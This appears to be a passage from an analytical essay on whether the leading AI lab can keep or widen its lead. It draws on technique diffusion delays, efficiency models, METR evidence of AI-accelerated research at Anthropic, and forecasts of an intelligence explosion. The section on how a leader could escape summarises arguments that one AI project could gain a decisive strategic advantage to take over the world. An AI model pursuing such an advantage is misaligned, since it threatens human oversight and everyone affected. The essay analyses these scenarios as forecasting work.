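Some followers also get strong results from relatively little compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4 on Epoch's index in January 2026, six and a half months after Grok 4's release. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train its model and xAI about 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as many. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Moonshot may have gained from distillation, but a lab that lacked the important techniques could hardly have matched Grok 4 with so much less compute.

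Individual techniques seem to have spread faster since 2023. Of the 11 techniques with a known delay, the three that became public before 2023 took 11, 12 and 74 months to reach a first rival. The eight since then took between two and nine months, with a median of just under five. OpenAI withheld the details of two of those eight, reasoning training and agent training, and rivals followed after 2.3 and 4.5 months.

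This comparison is biased toward shorter delays in the recent period, because a technique from 2025 can't yet have a delay of three years. In addition, four of the eight recent techniques came from DeepSeek, which publishes its methods. The known delays have become shorter, but it is impossible to tell whether the same is true of delays that haven't been disclosed.

So withholding technical details since 2023 has not visibly widened the gap on either measure. It may still have slowed rivals. More companies were competing, with far more money, and the gap might have narrowed further if OpenAI and Google had kept publishing.

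### What could widen the gap from here

Chinese labs now publish much of the research that other developers can read. DeepSeek alone published four of the 11 techniques. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licences for open-source exports. The controls might have little effect on DeepSeek's papers if officials approve licences quickly. If they don't, American labs would learn less from Chinese ones, and smaller developers that build on Chinese open models would probably suffer most.

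Labs may also stop releasing weights for commercial reasons. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model and only later released an open version, and Alibaba has sold its strongest recent models as an online service. In Epoch AI's July figures, both Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored higher than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model listed. If Moonshot and Z.ai also withheld the weights of their best models, the open-weight gap would jump even though no developer had become less capable. Outsiders would also lose the files that let them trace most of the recent techniques from one lab to another.

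## What a lead of a few months is worth if AI research speeds up

Since late 2024, the closest rival has usually matched OpenAI's best public model within three or four months. At the recent pace of progress, that is a modest lead. It would be worth much more if AI systems greatly sped up research and rivals still took three or four months to catch up.

Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of g each year, and rivals get every improvement L months late. The leader's advantage in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, is then:

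advantage = g^(L/12)

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year (g = 3) and rivals are four months behind, the leader's advantage is 3^(4/12), or about 1.4, so it gets the same results as a rival with 1.4 times as many chips. A ten-month delay, about as long as OpenAI kept its reasoning method secret, gives a 2.5-fold advantage. If research ran ten times faster, four months would bring 40 months of progress at the old pace, and the advantage would be 3^(40/12), or about 39-fold, which few rivals could make up for by buying chips.

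This calculation assumes only the leader has the progress made in those months, but labs also use what others publish. If the leader made 30% of the progress itself and everyone shared the rest, the 39-fold advantage would fall to 3^(0.3 × 40/12), or threefold. If it made only 10%, the advantage would be 1.4-fold. Any secrets the rivals had would reduce the advantage further.

### Where the threefold figure comes from

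The usual source is a statistical study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. They then let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

loss = A / (N · e^(aY))^α + B / (D · e^(bY))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and Y is the number of years since a starting date. The rates a and b describe how quickly algorithms improve the use of parameters and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. In the best fit, it doubles every 8.4 months, which means it grows about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold growth a year.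 With research ten times faster, a four-month lead would be worth a 256-fold gain in effective compute if the doubling time is 5 months, and a 7-fold gain if it is 14 months.

A second estimate is also about threefold a year, but for running models instead of training them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which hosting companies sell at close to cost, and divided out the falling price of hardware.

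Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that such figures agree by coincidence. He thinks running costs fell mainly because developers distilled ever-better large models into small ones. He also doubts a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training efficiency improves about fourfold a year. If a lab buys more chips, the share of their capacity in use drops from 60% to 40%, and engineers restore it to 60%, Amodei might count that as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But the lab has only returned to its earlier efficiency, and its compute total already includes the extra chips.

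Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and Amodei has far more experience, but there is good experimental support for part of Byrnes's case. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested common improvements on small models and found a total saving of less than tenfold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Two changes, the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both save more as models get larger. A lab that kept the same algorithms and bought more chips could therefore seem to be making algorithmic progress.

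Excluding those two changes, Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The choice of figure makes little difference to the value of a four-month lead today, but it makes a very large difference if research speeds up.

| Yearly gain | Source | 4-month lead | 10-month lead | 4-month lead, research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
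| 1.3-fold | Byrnes, core algorithms only | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 1.4 | 2.5 | 39 |
| 4-fold | Amodei | 1.6 | 3.2 | About 100 |

The lowest figure probably understates what a lab can hide, because Byrnes counts better data and methods for handling long texts separately. He also argues that some advances, including reasoning training, can't be expressed as an efficiency figure. It is hard to say how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 in mathematics, or whether any amount would have been enough.

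### The case that a leader could escape

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (the ability to take over the world) even if AI progress were fairly gradual. He restated the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. During the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology was plausibly enough for such an advantage, so if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough. Technology companies often have leads that long, and Kokotajlo thought a leading AI project could extend its lead by hoarding its ideas and attracting more talent and investment.

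In Situational Awareness, his 2024 essay series, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years, secret algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a lab would need two years of exclusive progress to gain a tenfold advantage and four years to gain a hundredfold one. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they protected their secrets, partly because he thought labs would soon run out of training text and need new methods such as reinforcement learning.

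He also thought labs could protect their secrets, since perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know how to implement a given breakthrough. Quantitative trading firms keep their methods private, even though people in the industry told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy a firm's edge.

Aschenbrenner was right that reinforcement learning would be important, but DeepSeek followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own after ten weeks, not two years. This doesn't entirely refute his prediction, because he expected labs to diverge only if they stopped their secrets from leaking.

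Buck and Anders think AI-driven research could give a company a secure lead, and they expect a company in that position to release its models more slowly. It might also sell more finished products, such as coding agents, which reveal less about the underlying model. They think gossip between labs might also dry up during very rapid progress.

If a lab used a new model only for its own research, rivals would not see that its method worked. Seeing this seems to have helped them most with reasoning models. If OpenAI had kept o1 for its own research, its competitors might have waited much longer to put serious effort into the method.

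### The case that rivals would keep up

Kokotajlo later decided that his argument had a serious flaw, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 100 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals gain 100 new ideas a year. The leader is a year ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would have to keep 1,000 ideas to itself.

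Kokotajlo compares labs that share nothing to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time between them stays the same. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration is like a wind pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks dramatically. He concluded that this works strongly against a lasting lead when progress is spread across many organisations. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start would probably have enough of an advantage.

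A lead can become shorter in time without becoming less valuable. The leader in the example still has 100 exclusive ideas, which may save it as much compute as before. In a reply to a commenter, Kokotajlo accepted that it might be better to measure a decisive advantage in ideas rather than time. His correction removes the reason to expect the advantage to grow automatically, but it doesn't show that the advantage would disappear.

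Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought a major world power might pull ahead of others technologically but doubted that a company could. One reason for doubt is that a lab gives up revenue by keeping its best technology to itself, and in a fast-growing economy, competitors that sell theirs could soon outspend it on research. The lab can sell a model's answers without explaining its methods, as OpenAI did with o1, but that still shows rivals what is possible.

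The economist Robin Hanson made a broader version of this argument in his 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He held that most progress comes from many small innovations by many organisations, so a project that cut itself off from the others would struggle to outgrow them. The record of AI techniques partly supports him. Seven of the 11 techniques compared earlier came from DeepSeek or Google, so a lab relying only on its own discoveries would have missed most of them. But the leader can read public papers while publishing nothing itself, and Aschenbrenner hoped American labs would do this.

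AI could also speed up copying. A lab that knows roughly what a rival has achieved could have thousands of agents write possible versions of the method, test them on small models and keep the ones that work. Academic researchers spent months doing this by hand to build RoseTTAFold after seeing an outline of AlphaFold 2. Agents at different labs may also find the same methods independently, since they would read the same papers and work on similar models.

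No published study seems to have measured how quickly agents can reproduce a frontier lab's method from what the lab discloses. Such a study would be hard to do well, because agents may get the method to work on a small model but not in a very large training run.

### Compute can protect a leader without secrecy

A rival that has copied a method still needs chips to use it, and sometimes to find out whether it works. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes tests on a 165-million-parameter model, about a tenth the size of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at any size, including FlashAttention, together cut compute about 3.5-fold. Josephson estimates that the transformer cuts compute 10- to 50-fold, but only at large scale. Multi-query attention also looked unimpressive in 2019, when models were too small for memory to be a serious problem.

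Tom Davidson, who researches AI forecasting and strategy, objects that researchers can predict results at large scale from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of chips, more than many outsiders can afford.

If Josephson is right, a copied method is worth less to a lab with little compute than to the leader. But the leader's research can't speed up without limit, because it also has to run experiments that use a lot of compute. Epoch AI points out that a lab with more compute can also run more AI systems as researchers. The capability gap could therefore widen even if every technique spread instantly.

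### What the evidence from 2026 shows

The best evidence about AI-driven research inside a lab comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

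Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

If Anthropic were progressing at exactly 1.9 times the old pace and other developers at exactly 1.4 times, Anthropic would gain on them each year by roughly half a year of progress at the old pace. METR suggests that the gap may instead arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

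Outsiders may not see a growing lead for some time. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos and no other change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could learn something valuable from the details. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

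The work AI does best may favour followers. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reproducing a known result is also fairly easy to check, whereas choosing a promising new direction isn't. In METR's original tests, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

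Models also did worse than people in a test of research judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement between humans.

*TastyBench* explains that good judgement about which experiments to run matters because it lets a researcher learn more from the same compute. A model with better judgement could therefore help the leading lab explore new ideas, but a rival with a similar model could use the same skill to work out what the leader had done.

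### How much faster research might become

The tenfold speed-up in the calculation above is hypothetical, and researchers disagree about whether AI could produce one without many more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a lab with a fixed staff and a fixed amount of compute for running AI researchers. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough and also needs less and less compute for the tasks it already does. The lab spreads its compute too thinly if AI takes over new tasks without these efficiency gains. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress.

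Each condition requires a rate of return above 1. For efficiency, the return is the number of times effective compute doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The equivalent figure for taking over new tasks is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations.

The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Faster efficiency progress therefore makes an acceleration more likely and makes each month of lead worth more once it happens. However, the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could still slow progress.

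Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the twofold speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against the strongest claims that compute limits research, because AI labour had grown faster while compute growth had not accelerated. He thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later. He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even without continuing acceleration. A fixed four-month delay would then be worth a serious advantage of about 2.1- to 3-fold, though a rival with more chips could overcome it.

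### Whether the delay shrinks as research speeds up

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the delay between labs shrinks in proportion to the speed of research. If research runs s times faster, the leader's advantage is g^(s × L/12), where L is the delay in months and g is the factor by which algorithms improve in a year at the original speed. The advantage stays the same if L also falls by a factor of s, and grows if L falls by less.

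The table uses g = 3 and a four-month delay, with one month to work out the method and three to train a new model.

| What happens to the delay | Advantage if research is twice as fast | Advantage if research is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| All of it shrinks in proportion | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Only the time to work out the method shrinks | 1.9 | 17 |
| None of it shrinks | 2.1 | 39 |

Training time matters most in the second case, but if each new model took three months to train, the leader would also have to wait before it could use its latest discoveries in a finished model. Some techniques need much shorter runs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from an existing base model in little more than a week, so the delay in copying a similar method could become very short.

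A longer period of secrecy could outweigh all of this. Suppose the leader hid every improvement for ten months and rivals then needed another four to follow. If research were only twice as fast, the leader would make 28 months of normal progress in those 14 months. At a normal rate of threefold improvement per year, its advantage would be 3^(28/12), or about 13-fold. Rivals would reduce that by making some of the same discoveries themselves, but how many is unknown.

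Public models provide only a weak test so far of whether labs catch up faster when progress speeds up. Google took 3.4 months to match GPT-5, and Anthropic took 2.8 months to match GPT-5.4 Pro the following year. If progress across the field was 1.4 times faster by then, a proportionally shorter delay would have been 2.4 months. The actual delay was about 12 days longer, a difference that could easily come from the timing of a single release.
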